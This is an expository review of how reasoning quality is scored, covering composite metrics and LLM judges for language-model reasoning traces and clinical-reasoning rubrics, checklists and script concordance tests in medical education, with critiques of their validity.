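The usual method is a weighted average. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, scored seven language models from 0 to 1 on six dimensions:

- correctness
- consistency of the answer over three attempts
- robustness to rewording of the question
- efficiency, which combines correctness with brevity
- stability, the similarity of the traces over three attempts
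- local logical coherence, the absence of contradictions between neighboring sentences

Averaging lets strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a model that gains 0.2 in coherence and loses 0.2 in correctness keeps the same score, which few hospitals would accept. Şenol and colleagues therefore offer seven sets of weights, which they call illustrative, for different uses. Correctness gets 40% of the weight for medical triage, and coherence gets 35% for legal work.

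The choice of weights made almost no difference to the ranking. Six of the seven sets of weights produced the same order, and the seventh swapped two pairs of models whose scores were within 0.005 of each other. Correctness, consistency, robustness and efficiency tend to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.93, so moving weight from one to another changes little. Some of this overlap is built in, because the formula for efficiency includes correctness. Equal weights give two-thirds of the total to these four dimensions, which largely track accuracy, so equal weighting isn't neutral.

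A dimension also has little effect on a ranking when all the models score about the same on it, whatever its weight. In the legal scheme, coherence has more than twice the weight of correctness (35% against 15%), but the seven models differ by at most 0.101 in coherence and by as much as 0.357 in correctness. Coherence can therefore add at most about 0.035 to the gap between two models' totals, while correctness can add about 0.054.

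### How TRACE scores an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, built a composite that scores only the form of a trace. It draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose account of argument educators also use to score students. Toulmin's parts are the claim, the data, the warrant (why the data support the claim), the backing (support for the warrant), the qualifier (how certain the claim is) and the rebuttal (exceptions and counterarguments). The psychologist John Flavell's work on how people monitor their own thinking supplies two more labels, monitoring and evaluation. A small language model gives each sentence any of the eight labels, or none. The formula is

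TRACE = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence.

State validity measures how closely the labels of each sentence match an approved list, averaged over the trace. The list contains claim, data, warrant, backing, evaluation and some pairs of these. A claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, and a sentence that only monitors or qualifies scores 0. Transition coherence depends on the order of the sentences:

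transition coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) ÷ all transitions + 1).

Moving from data to a claim is a good transition, as is moving from monitoring to a claim. Moving from monitoring to more monitoring, or to a qualifier, is a bad one. Most other moves are neutral. Here is how the formula treats a short invented trace about a train that covers 150 km in two hours:

| Sentence | Label | State validity |
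|---|---|---|
| Speed is distance divided by time. | Backing | 1 |
| The train's speed is 75 km/h. | Claim | 1 |
| Let me check that. | Monitoring | 0 |
| I may be wrong. | Qualifier | 0 |

State validity is 0.5. The three transitions are good, neutral and bad, so transition coherence is also 0.5, as is the total score. Deleting the last two sentences raises the total to 1, and it would still be 1 if the writer had put 750 km/h. TRACE therefore penalizes expressed doubt, even though Toulmin treats the qualifier as a proper part of an argument. A count of uncertainty markers would rank the two versions in the opposite order.

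TRACE's labels are only moderately reliable. When three researchers labeled 400 sentences by hand, their agreement had a kappa of 0.67. The labeling model's average F1 score against them was also 0.67 (F1 penalizes both missed and false labels, and 1 is perfect). The model did best on qualifiers, or hedges, at 0.82, and worst on warrants, the inferences that hold an argument together, at 0.55.

Kim and Yang justify the weight of 0.7 by arguing that sentences need to be well formed before the flow between them matters. That weight also gave close to the highest correlation with accuracy. They chose which transitions count as good or bad by trying the possible combinations and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy. They therefore needed the correct answers to design the score, although scoring a new trace doesn't require them. If they tuned the score on the same benchmarks they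 report, as seems likely, some of the reported correlation comes from this search.

### Seven models and 273 data points

That correlation is 0.741. Kim and Yang collected about 26,300 answers from seven models on 39 benchmarks, then calculated each model's average TRACE and average accuracy on each benchmark. The correlation is across the resulting 273 pairs of averages, not across individual answers or models.

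Within each model, TRACE scores and accuracy correlate at 0.78 to 0.91 across the 39 benchmarks, but differences in difficulty between benchmarks could produce most of this correlation. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, got 99% of a set of school mathematics problems right with a TRACE score of 0.75, and 35% of a set of hard history questions right with a score of 0.51. A model that hedges more on hard subjects would show this pattern even if TRACE scores did not differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

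According to the lay summary of *TRACE*, AI systems that reasoned more logically were more accurate, but the comparison covers only seven models. Averaging each model's results over all the benchmarks gives a correlation of about 0.5 between TRACE score and accuracy, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. On the AIME mathematics contests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 had almost identical TRACE scores (0.582 and 0.581), but Claude got 32% of the problems right and DeepSeek 92%.

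Kim and Yang also compared individual answers. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones in all six groups of subjects, by 0.038 to 0.071, but these comparisons have the same weakness because they pool easy and hard questions. A further test held the question constant by pairing answers from two models and checking whether GPT-4.1 preferred the one with the higher TRACE score. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the test found 64% in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50% in creative writing. This evidence is fairer but much weaker, and it measures agreement with GPT-4.1's preference rather than correctness.

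Şenol and colleagues found no link between coherence and correctness. Across 28 model-benchmark pairs, the correlation was −0.083 (95% interval −0.435 to 0.291). Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest coherence of the seven models (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). However, their measure detects contradictions only between consecutive sentences, and a one-sentence answer automatically scores 1, so a model can look coherent because it barely reasons.

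Their seven model averages give a correlation of about −0.5, nearly the same size as the figure for TRACE but with the opposite sign, and the interval again includes zero. Seven models are too few to show whether models with better-formed reasoning are more accurate.

### A stable ability or a writing style

A profile reports each dimension separately, so it doesn't trade one against another. In *ThinkProbe* (Kerkouri, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a program turns each trace into a graph with eight kinds of node and six kinds of link, without having a language model write the graph. It then computes 19 metrics in five dimensions: breadth, depth, structure, metacognition and efficiency.

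Kerkouri and colleagues applied this to 4,200 traces from seven models, which answered 200 open-ended questions in ten domains. In four of the five dimensions, variance between models exceeded variance between domains, by up to four times. The fifth, structure, depended more on the domain. They conclude that the structure of reasoning is a stable property of a model.

A score can differ consistently between models without measuring an ability. Handwriting varies more between people than between essay topics, but it doesn't measure the quality of an essay. The ratio of model variance to domain variance also leaves out variation among a single model's traces. If models accounted for 4% of the variance, domains for 1% and individual traces for the other 95%, the ratio would still be four.

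An ability should predict success at something, but open-ended questions have no answer key to test that against. Some evidence suggests that stable differences can be habits rather than abilities. Thinking models express doubt more often than other models, although doubt is a weak guide to whether they are right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that longer traces don't fully explain the difference. At similar trace lengths, except the shortest, text-only thinking models still expressed doubt, corrected themselves and tested hypotheses more often than other models.

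One way to separate style from ability would be to tell each model to write tersely, then tell it to explore alternatives, and compare its profile and accuracy under the two instructions. If the profile changed a lot and accuracy stayed the same, the profile would mostly reflect style.

### Halo effects and the Filtered Reasoning Score

Scores on different dimensions may not be independent, because a rater who likes an essay overall may give it high marks for grammar, evidence and organization alike. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human raters since at least 1920. The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had judges assess one criterion at a time to limit the effect.

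In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, GPT-4o-mini rates each trace from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (internal consistency, without unjustified leaps), coherence, utility and factuality, and the four ratings get equal weight. It gives all four in one reply, which could easily produce a halo effect, where one overall impression shapes every rating. Over 54 pairs of a model and a benchmark, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, but with factuality at only 0.35 to 0.61. Three-quarters of the score therefore comes from something close to a single judgment. Ranking the models on faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.994).

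High correlations don't prove a halo. A stronger model may really be better on all three dimensions, and the definitions overlap, since unjustified leaps lower faithfulness and missing connections lower coherence. To account for this in model judges' ratings of student essays, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, removed the part of each rating that essay quality and judge severity could explain, then correlated what was left. A halo remained, and asking for each dimension in a separate call halved it. The study found no credible evidence that the models' halo was larger than that of trained human raters. Rating the Filtered Reasoning Score's traces with four separate calls would show how much of the overlap comes from the judge.

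Sunkavalli also found that judges whose scores correlate about equally well with human scores can still differ greatly in severity. The correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the judges' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. A pass mark set with one judge may therefore be far too strict or too lenient with another.

The correct answer in the prompt for *Filtered Reasoning Score* could also strongly affect the scores. In an exam-grading experiment, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. However, GPT-4o-mini judges more than the answer. It gave 2 out of 5 on every dimension to a trace that reached the right answer after contradicting itself and repeating the calculation four times.

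Ten people rated 500 of the traces to check the judge, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.73. The human and model ratings were within one point of each other 78% of the time, compared with 52% for ratings picked at random. But the people, like the model, saw the correct answers, so both could share the same bias. Only one person rated each trace, so the check couldn't measure how well people agreed with one another.

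The final score covers only the 10% of traces in which the model was most confident, based on the probabilities it assigned to its own words. This filter explains much of why Qwen2.5-7B fell from first of nine models on accuracy to seventh on the final score, while a small DeepSeek model rose from eighth to second. Among their most confident traces, the DeepSeek model was right 70.2% of the time and Qwen 64.5%, so accuracy alone would have put DeepSeek ahead after filtering. Phi-4-Reasoning shows more clearly what the ratings add. It had the highest accuracy on its most confident traces, at 79.3%, but ranked only sixth on the final score because many of those traces reached the answer and then repeated themselves.

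### Flawed reasoning with a right answer

Hiding the answer key may not help if the judge can solve the problem. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* with 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that had valid answers but flawed reasoning. They created the flaws by removing a premise from the question, deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps or replacing the argument with a circular one. The judges did not receive the correct answers. For comparison, they also graded sound solutions, as well as flawed solutions with wrong answers.

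The table gives the share of solutions that each group judged correctly. Process reward models are trained to score each step of a solution.

| Judges | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward models | 79.3–89.8% | 69.5–93.8% | 41.6–67.8% |
| Nine large reasoning models | 90.5–96.6% | 97.4–99.9% | 25.2–83.4% |
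| People | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

All the judges did worst when flawed reasoning led to a right answer. Among the large reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of these flaws, and Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4%. Each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems itself. The 195 people beat most of the models, but they graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones.

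Process reward models caught 74–91% of the circular arguments but only 18–49% of the missing steps, and people were also close to chance on missing steps. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the right distance between the stops, 25 miles, without using the 15. DeepSeek R1 detected this omission but accepted the solution on the grounds that the student must have done the subtraction "internally". Many teachers would also accept it, so some of these errors are disagreements about how much a solution has to spell out.

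Sun and colleagues also tested directly whether the answer influences the verdict. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected 50.5–87.3% of the altered solutions. The answer therefore strongly affects the verdict, but not all of that effect is bias, because the new answer no longer follows from the steps and a careful judge should catch that mistake.

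Sun and colleagues suspect that process reward models accept flawed steps partly because of their training data. Developers often label a step by having a language model continue the solution from that point many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step or put shuffled ones back in order, so a flawed step can still get a high label, and the process reward model then learns to accept it.

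## Rubrics and checklists for clinical reasoning

A hospital admission note usually ends with an assessment that summarizes the patient's problem, names possible diagnoses and explains why one is more likely than the others. Medical teachers can score this assessment with a rubric, a list of features with points attached. Several of these rubrics reward features that a rater can recognize without knowing the final diagnosis, so they work much like the structural metrics for language models.

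### Two notes scored with Revised-IDEA

In *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, Schaye, Miller and colleagues describe Revised-IDEA, a rubric for scoring notes by residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training). It is named after its four parts: interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of the leading diagnosis, and alternatives explained. A note can earn 0 to 10 points, and 6 or more counts as high-quality.

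Here are two invented notes about the 61-year-old man with the torn aorta. One doctor writes:

> A 61-year-old smoker with high blood pressure has had acute chest pain for two hours. The most likely cause is a heart attack, because his ECG is abnormal and his troponin is raised. A pulmonary embolism is less likely, because his oxygen level is normal and his legs are not swollen.

Another writes:

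> He has had acute chest pain for two hours, and it radiates to his back. His blood pressure is 40 points lower in one arm and his chest X-ray shows a widened aorta, so this is an aortic dissection.

| Part | How it earns points | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary (0–4) | 1 each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and medical terms that classify the problem, such as "acute" | 4 | 3 |
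| Differential (0–2) | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, or if it names a category such as "cardiac"; 2 if both list and ranking are explicit | 2 | 0 |
| Leading diagnosis (0–2) | 1 for one objective finding that explains it; 2 for two or more | 2 | 2 |
| Alternatives (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 5 |
| Diagnosis | | Wrong | Right |

The first note gets full marks although it doesn't account for the blood pressure difference and misses the diagnosis. The second falls one point short of high quality. If its writer had mentioned the man's high blood pressure, it would have scored 6 and passed even without a differential.

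Schaye and colleagues used the rubric to rate notes without the patients' full charts, so they could judge only whether a note demonstrated reasoning. They expect a supervisor who uses the rubric to assess accuracy as well.

### The evidence for Revised-IDEA

Four physicians developed the rubric by scoring 90 notes with an earlier version, called IDEA, and discussing their disagreements. They then scored 252 notes by 30 trainees at a New York medical center. Three of them rated the same 50 notes and agreed closely (ICC 0.84, 95% interval 0.74 to 0.90), but all three had helped to write the rubric. Other teachers found it easy to use after a 15-minute introduction, though that isn't evidence that their scores would agree.

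It's also hard to say how much the new wording improved agreement. In the first round, with the original IDEA, the ICC was 0.55, based on 15 notes, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.84. The physicians also practiced together a lot between the two measurements.

The average note scored 5.75 out of 10. The summary contributed 3.37 of a possible 4 points, and the other three parts together contributed about 2.4 of a possible 6. Most trainees therefore described the patient well but did much less to justify the diagnosis. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the parts of a score rise and fall together, was 0.53 for all four parts and 0.69 without the summary, so two notes with the same total can have quite different strengths.

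Only 53% of the notes reached the cut-off of 6. The panel set this cut-off with the Hofstee method, in which judges state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept. The cut-off also depends partly on the notes' scores, so the 53% reflects both the quality of the notes and how many failures the panel would accept.

Schaye and colleagues cover four of Messick's five sources of validity evidence: content, response process, internal structure and consequences. Their evidence on consequences is the cut-off score, which doesn't show what happens to trainees or patients once the scores matter. They had too few trainees to examine the fifth source, relations to other variables. The study therefore doesn't show whether doctors who score higher diagnose more accurately or whether their patients do better. Researchers could test the link with accuracy by waiting until each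 patient's diagnosis was settled and checking whether high-scoring notes had been right more often.

### IDEA and CRANAPL

The original IDEA tool, a 15-item form for medical students' admission notes, has some evidence of this kind. Its scores correlated with students' final grades in internal medicine at 0.24 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.33), which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in grades. Unreliable ratings may have weakened the correlation, since ICCs among 22 trained raters ranged from 0.29 to 0.67. But grades reflect much besides diagnosis, so even a stronger correlation would be indirect evidence.

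*Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists* (Kotwal, Klimpl and colleagues, 2019) studied practicing hospital doctors rather than trainees. Its rubric, CRANAPL, has nine items and a maximum score of 14. Besides the summary, diagnoses and plans, it gives points for acknowledging uncertainty, estimating the length of stay and considering whether the patient may need more intensive care. Two raters scored 285 notes by 120 doctors at three Maryland hospitals. The raters' ICC was 0.83, about as high as for Revised-IDEA, but Cronbach's alpha was only 0.43.

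Notes rated higher for overall reasoning and clarity also had higher CRANAPL scores. However, the same two raters gave those ratings just before they scored each note, so a halo effect could explain some of the relationship. Ratings from independent raters would have been better evidence.

Length is another possible explanation for high scores. Notes in the lowest-scoring quarter averaged 167 words, and those in the highest-scoring quarter averaged 380. After Kotwal and colleagues adjusted for hospital and diagnosis, the association between length and score was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.065). Length could still matter, because the hospitals with longer notes also had higher scores, and the adjustment removes that part of the association.

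The rubric's scores have not been linked to better care either. Patients stayed in the hospital about four days on average whether their doctor's note scored high or low. Kotwal and colleagues chose patients with fever, abdominal pain, fainting or dizziness partly because doctors often misdiagnose these problems, but they did not compare the scores with diagnostic accuracy. They left the effect on patients to future research.

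### Automated scoring of admission notes

Supervisors rarely have time to score every note. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues, 2025) reports on programs that apply part of Revised-IDEA to residents' notes at New York University (NYU) and the University of Cincinnati. The programs do not score the summary, which was too complex for them, and they combine the two explanation scores into one.

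For the differential, the program that worked best at Cincinnati looks for names of diagnoses and phrases that rank them. It then follows a short rule:

- 0 points for fewer than two different diagnoses
- 2 points for two diagnoses and a ranking phrase
- 1 point for anything else

This is a count of hypotheses plus a small word list. It reproduced human scores fairly well on 92 new notes, with F1 scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80 for notes worth 0, 1 and 2 points. NYU used a small language model that its researchers had trained on clinical notes. On 155 new notes, it identified those worth 0 points with an AUROC of 0.87 and those worth 2 with an AUROC of 0.89. In earlier tests, its AUROC for notes worth 1 point was only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so the team gives a note 1 point when neither of the other labels applies.

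Explanations were harder to score. The NYU model had an AUROC of 0.85 for identifying notes with full marks for explanation, and a different model at Cincinnati had 0.75. Neither could reliably separate partial explanations from missing ones.

All of these figures measure agreement with human raters. If Revised-IDEA rewards something other than good diagnosis, an automated scorer that matches the raters will reward it too. Schaye and colleagues describe the link between poor documentation and diagnostic error as a hypothesis. The Cincinnati rule, applied correctly, would give the wrong chest-pain note 2 points and the right one 0.

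Both hospitals plan dashboards that show residents targets and how many of their notes earn full marks. A resident could meet the target for differentials by adding "pneumonia is less likely" to every note. The dashboards are meant for feedback rather than high-stakes grading, so residents have less reason to cheat, but one who wants a better number may still learn to write for the program.

Human ratings can also be a poor standard to copy. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students' clinical reasoning* (Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reviews a program that scored essays in which medical students justified a diagnosis. Its scores correlated with teachers' ratings at 0.28 to 0.53, while the teachers' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.13 to 0.33. This can happen when a program evens out differences between individual raters, but it would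 still reproduce any bias they share.

### Three instruments and 230 students

If several instruments measure clinical reasoning, their scores for the same students should correlate. Covin, Longo and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* with about 230 medical students who had just finished 18 months of preclinical study.

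The students wrote notes about a patient with shortness of breath, and the researchers scored them with two instruments. The Clinical Reasoning Task checklist (CRT) lists 24 tasks, such as considering alternative diagnoses and choosing tests, and gives a point every time a student performs one. The Summary Statement Assessment Rubric (SSAR) scores the summary for accuracy, medical vocabulary and three other qualities. A third instrument, the Patient Note Scoring rubric (PNS), covers the recorded findings, the differential and the planned tests. The researchers used it only on notes that 16 of the students wrote about a second patient, who had memory loss.

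For comparison, all but one of the students took the Clinical Data Interpretation test (CDI), which has 72 multiple-choice questions about how likely a diagnosis is in light of a new finding. It is closely related to the script concordance test. These are the correlations:

| | CDI test | CRT | SSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT (a point per task) | 0.17 | – | – |
| SSAR (summary) | 0.11 | 0.16 | – |
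| PNS (16 notes only) | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The CRT was very reliable (ICC 0.978), but its scores accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the CDI. Students earned between 1 and 30 points. A student who considered an alternative diagnosis and returned to it twice could earn three points for what might be a single idea.

The correlation of 0.71 looks much better, but with 16 notes its 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.89. Long notes could also raise both scores. But in the same 16 notes, CRT points for considering alternatives correlated at just 0.09 with the PNS score for the differential, although both are supposed to reflect how students handle rival diagnoses. Sixteen notes are too few to show that the two are unrelated, but there is no sign of a strong link.

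Three limitations of this evidence count against dismissing the instruments. The students worked through the first case in small groups before writing their own notes, which probably made the notes more alike and weakened the correlations. One case is also a small sample of anyone's reasoning. The CDI is another written test, so a low correlation with it doesn't show that the notes failed to reflect how well students would diagnose real patients.

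### Teaching students to use experts' words

Revised-IDEA and the SSAR both reward semantic qualifiers, which are abstract medical terms with opposites, such as "acute" and "chronic" or "proximal" and "distal". For example, if a patient says that both knees have hurt for years, a clinician using these terms would report chronic bilateral knee pain. Researchers have studied these terms since the 1990s as signs of well-organized medical knowledge.

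Broader signs of organization accompany right answers. In *Problem formulation by medical students*, 12 of 32 students correctly diagnosed a complex case. Eleven of those 12 used higher-order medical concepts, and six stated how the concepts were related. Of the 20 students who were wrong, 11 used such concepts and one stated a relation. Stating relations may help students find the diagnosis, but explaining how the findings fit together is also easier once they know the answer.

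Teaching students the vocabulary can test whether it improves diagnosis. Nendaz and Bordage tried this in 2002 in workshops that used videotapes of students examining standardized patients (people trained to act out a medical problem). Deschênes and colleagues report that the students who attended used significantly more semantic qualifiers than a control group (p = 0.006), but their write-ups did not contain more of them, and their diagnoses were no more accurate (p > 0.56). Nendaz and Bordage suggested that the qualifiers may be necessary for describing a problem efficiently but are not enough for good diagnosis. The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that training can increase students' use of qualifiers without a detectable gain in accuracy.

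The same can happen with hypothesis breadth. In a small trial, seven doctors who used diagnostic checklists considered an average of 6.5 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 for seven doctors who worked as usual. The checklist group had a lower error rate (11.2% against 17.8%), but the two groups made only 17 errors between them, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The review by Deschênes and colleagues includes a study that measured students' reasoning in group discussions by how often they said "if", "then", "when" and "because". The frequencies varied with the focus of the session, for example whether the group was discussing causes or the probability of a disease, so comparing two students' counts would make sense only if they had the same task.

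### Patient management problems

Medical examiners in the 1970s tried to score reasoning more directly with patient management problems. A candidate read about a patient and selected actions from a list of questions, examinations, tests and treatments. A panel of experts had weighted each action, and the weights of the chosen actions determined the score.

A list of this kind suggests things the candidate might not have thought of. Norman and Feightner (1981), in *A comparison of behaviour on simulated patients and patient management problems*, measured how much difference this makes. They wrote four cases in two formats, one on paper and one for an actor to play, and gave them to 65 final-year medical students. On paper, the students selected 20% to 150% more actions than they performed with the actors, depending on the part of the case. Differences between formats and cases explained more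 of the variation than consistent differences between students did. A paper case could therefore make a student look much more thorough than they would be with patients.

The scores were only loosely related to other measures of skill. According to Norcini (1985), the correlation was 0.2 to 0.5 with multiple-choice scores and low to moderate with ratings of clinical performance.

Changing the scoring formula didn't help much. *Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* compared nine scoring systems on 16 problems from a certifying examination, with data from 4,590 first-time candidates. Some systems rewarded efficiency, others data gathering or the choice of therapy. Scores from all nine correlated highly with one another but only moderately with training directors' ratings of the candidates' clinical competence. They also correlated highly with multiple-choice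 scores, so the problems may have added little to what a cheaper multiple-choice test of knowledge measures.

Experts often disagreed about how much each action was worth, and experienced clinicians did not always score well. In 1992, the Medical Council of Canada replaced patient management problems in its licensing examination with key-feature problems, according to its *CDM Guidelines* (2012). These give credit only for the few decisions critical to a case. They are harder to pad with extra steps, but examiners must know which decisions are critical, so the score is no longer structural.

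### Why experts may show fewer steps

Thoroughness is also central to a long dispute about checklists in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates rotate through short stations, often with an actor playing the patient. An examiner can tick off each expected question or action, or rate the whole performance on a scale. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) became the main basis for a widespread belief that rating scales capture expertise and checklists do not.

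That belief rested on two psychiatry stations. In 2019, Wood and Pugh tested it on 27 stations in internal medicine, with residents in their first to fourth years of training. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one. Checklist scores can therefore reflect growing skill among residents, but the study didn't include doctors with decades of practice.

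How well a checklist works probably depends largely on its items. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes lists of everything a candidate might examine from lists of only the findings that separate the competing diagnoses. Earlier research had found that the selective lists produced more generalizable scores. An expert who makes four well-chosen checks can score well on a selective list but badly on one with 25 items. Writing a selective list requires knowing which diagnoses are competing.

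A skilled doctor might leave a shorter record for several reasons. Experience lets a doctor recognize a common pattern quickly and ask only the questions that could change the diagnosis. Experts also compress several findings into a single idea, so "heart failure" can stand for breathlessness, difficulty breathing when lying flat, and swollen legs. A rubric that counts findings may give three points to the student who lists them and one to the specialist who names the syndrome. Doctors also write for colleagues, and may leave out steps that any colleague would take for granted.

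Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981), in *Clinical problem‐solving by medical students*, found that diagnosis and management improved with training, but the form of reasoning did not change by most measures. They compared students from three classes with practicing doctors and followed 22 students from before their clinical placements to their first year after graduation. Each participant examined a simulated patient, then watched a video of the encounter and recalled what they had been thinking. The only measure of the reasoning process related to both training and results was a score for the content of the hypotheses.

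A short record is not evidence of expertise. A score based on form alone would be the same for a careless doctor who wrote two lines because she stopped thinking and an expert who wrote the same two lines because the case was easy.

### From GPT-4 to REACT-AI

Researchers soon applied these rubrics to language models. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), GPT-4 and two groups of doctors worked through the same kind of cases, and raters scored their reasoning with Revised-IDEA:

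| | Median score (0–10) | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 2.8% |

Diagnostic accuracy was similar in all three groups. The residents had the lowest scores but by far the fewest responses with incorrect reasoning, possibly because a fuller response earns more points and leaves more room for mistakes, which the rubric doesn't penalize. GPT-4's median score of 10 means that at least half of its responses earned full marks, so the rubric would have had little room to show improvement in the much stronger models that followed.

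Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) object in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that most later studies of models used rubrics made for a single study. In September 2026 they published the protocol for a more general rubric, REACT-AI. It has 13 items in four domains: data gathering, interpretation, management, and reflection on one's own thinking. The items include contingency planning, recognition of uncertainty and awareness of cognitive bias. A rater gives each item 1 to 3 points by matching the response to written descriptions. The averages for the four domains add up to a total between 4 and 12.

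The study will test models from six AI companies with and without extended reasoning, for 12 conditions. In each condition, the model will answer five emergency cases three times, for 180 responses in total. Medical students and a panel of five experienced clinicians will answer the same cases. If REACT-AI measures skill, the clinicians should score above senior students, and senior students above junior ones. That result would be the kind of evidence the Revised-IDEA validation lacked, although five clinicians are a small group.

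Two trained examiners will score every response in this phase without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Model judges will also score the AI responses. For the main score, no model will judge responses from its own family. The judges won't see a reference answer, which removes one source of answer leakage. In the second phase, the judges alone will score 3,600 responses to 100 new cases. To qualify, they must first agree with the examiners at a weighted kappa of at least 0.60, which treats near misses as less serious, and an ICC above 0.75. Items that miss either threshold will go back to human raters. The kappa threshold is demanding, since raters using the original REACT tool, an older rubric for human clinicians, reached only 0.56.

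Agha and colleagues have kept the rubric from the expert panel to guard against gaming. Clinicians who knew that it rewards reflection would mention their doubts and possible biases more often without reasoning any better. But the researchers instruct every participant to reason step by step in all four domains, including reflection. This reveals part of what the rubric rewards, and models may follow such instructions more exhaustively than busy clinicians do.

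Agha and colleagues have no results yet and expect to report in winter 2027. When they wrote the protocol, 173 student scripts were sealed and unscored, and they had not yet recruited the expert panel. The judges will also record the share of false or invented statements in each response. This could show whether well-structured answers contain fewer errors, but that comparison is exploratory under the protocol.

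## Script concordance tests: scoring how beliefs change

In a script concordance test, the test taker reads a short case and a hypothesis, learns one new finding, and rates how much it strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. Medical schools use these tests to examine how people interpret evidence while a diagnosis is still uncertain. The tests involve no writing, whereas rubrics such as Revised-IDEA depend on what a doctor writes down, which can give longer notes an advantage.

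### A question and its score

Here is an invented question about the 61-year-old man with chest pain:

> A 61-year-old man has had severe chest pain for an hour. You are thinking of an aortic dissection. You then learn that he has had high blood pressure for years. An aortic dissection is now: −2 (all but excluded), −1 (less likely), 0 (as likely as before), +1 (more likely), +2 (all but confirmed).

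Bernard Charlin of the University of Montreal described the format in 2000. Its name comes from illness scripts, the networks of knowledge in a doctor's memory that link a disease to its usual findings. According to the theory behind the test, people with better scripts give ratings closer to those of experienced doctors.

The question has no single right answer. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test individually, and their ratings determine what each option is worth. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, give the usual rule:

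credit = panel members who chose the option ÷ panel members who chose the most popular option.

Suppose that ten experts answer the question about the dissection:

| Rating | Experts | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |

A test taker's total is the average credit over all questions, as a percentage. Someone who always picked the panel's most common answer would get 100%. The experts themselves would score lower because they disagree with each other, and on this question the ten of them would average 0.77. The score measures how closely a person matches the panel's most common answers, which even a good doctor may not always do.

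Some disagreement among panel members is intentional. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which panel members' answers vary are better at detecting differences in experience than questions on which everyone agrees, although very wide disagreement is noise. They recommend at least 15 panel members for important examinations. An hour-long test has about 60 questions on 20 cases.

### Why the test is a borderline case

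The test counts as a structural metric in that the final answer, the man's eventual diagnosis, doesn't affect the score. A test taker can earn full credit for +1 even if the man turns out to have had a heart attack. But each rating is itself a small answer that is checked against the panel's ratings, so the test can't be scored from its form alone or without experts in the subject.

The panel's ratings are also a weaker standard than the one used for calibration, which compares confidence with what happened. If most of the panel overreacts to a finding, a test taker who reacts correctly loses credit.

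The same answer sheet also yields some purely structural metrics that don't require a panel, such as the share of ratings that are 0 or the share that are −2 or +2.

The test can detect a failure to use a finding, which counts of hypotheses miss. In the invented case, the doctor who diagnosed a heart attack never used the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms. A question could give her that finding and ask how it affected the likelihood of a heart attack. But because the question would supply both the hypothesis and the finding, it couldn't show whether she would have thought of either on her own. Patient management problems had a similar weakness.

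### Scores and experience

Scores generally rise with training. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* reports an average of 64.0 for 598 third-year medical students and 68.9 for 584 fourth-year students, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a smaller comparison, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students averaged 64.9. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) includes a radiation oncology test on which residents averaged 71.2 and medical students on hospital placements averaged 51.6.

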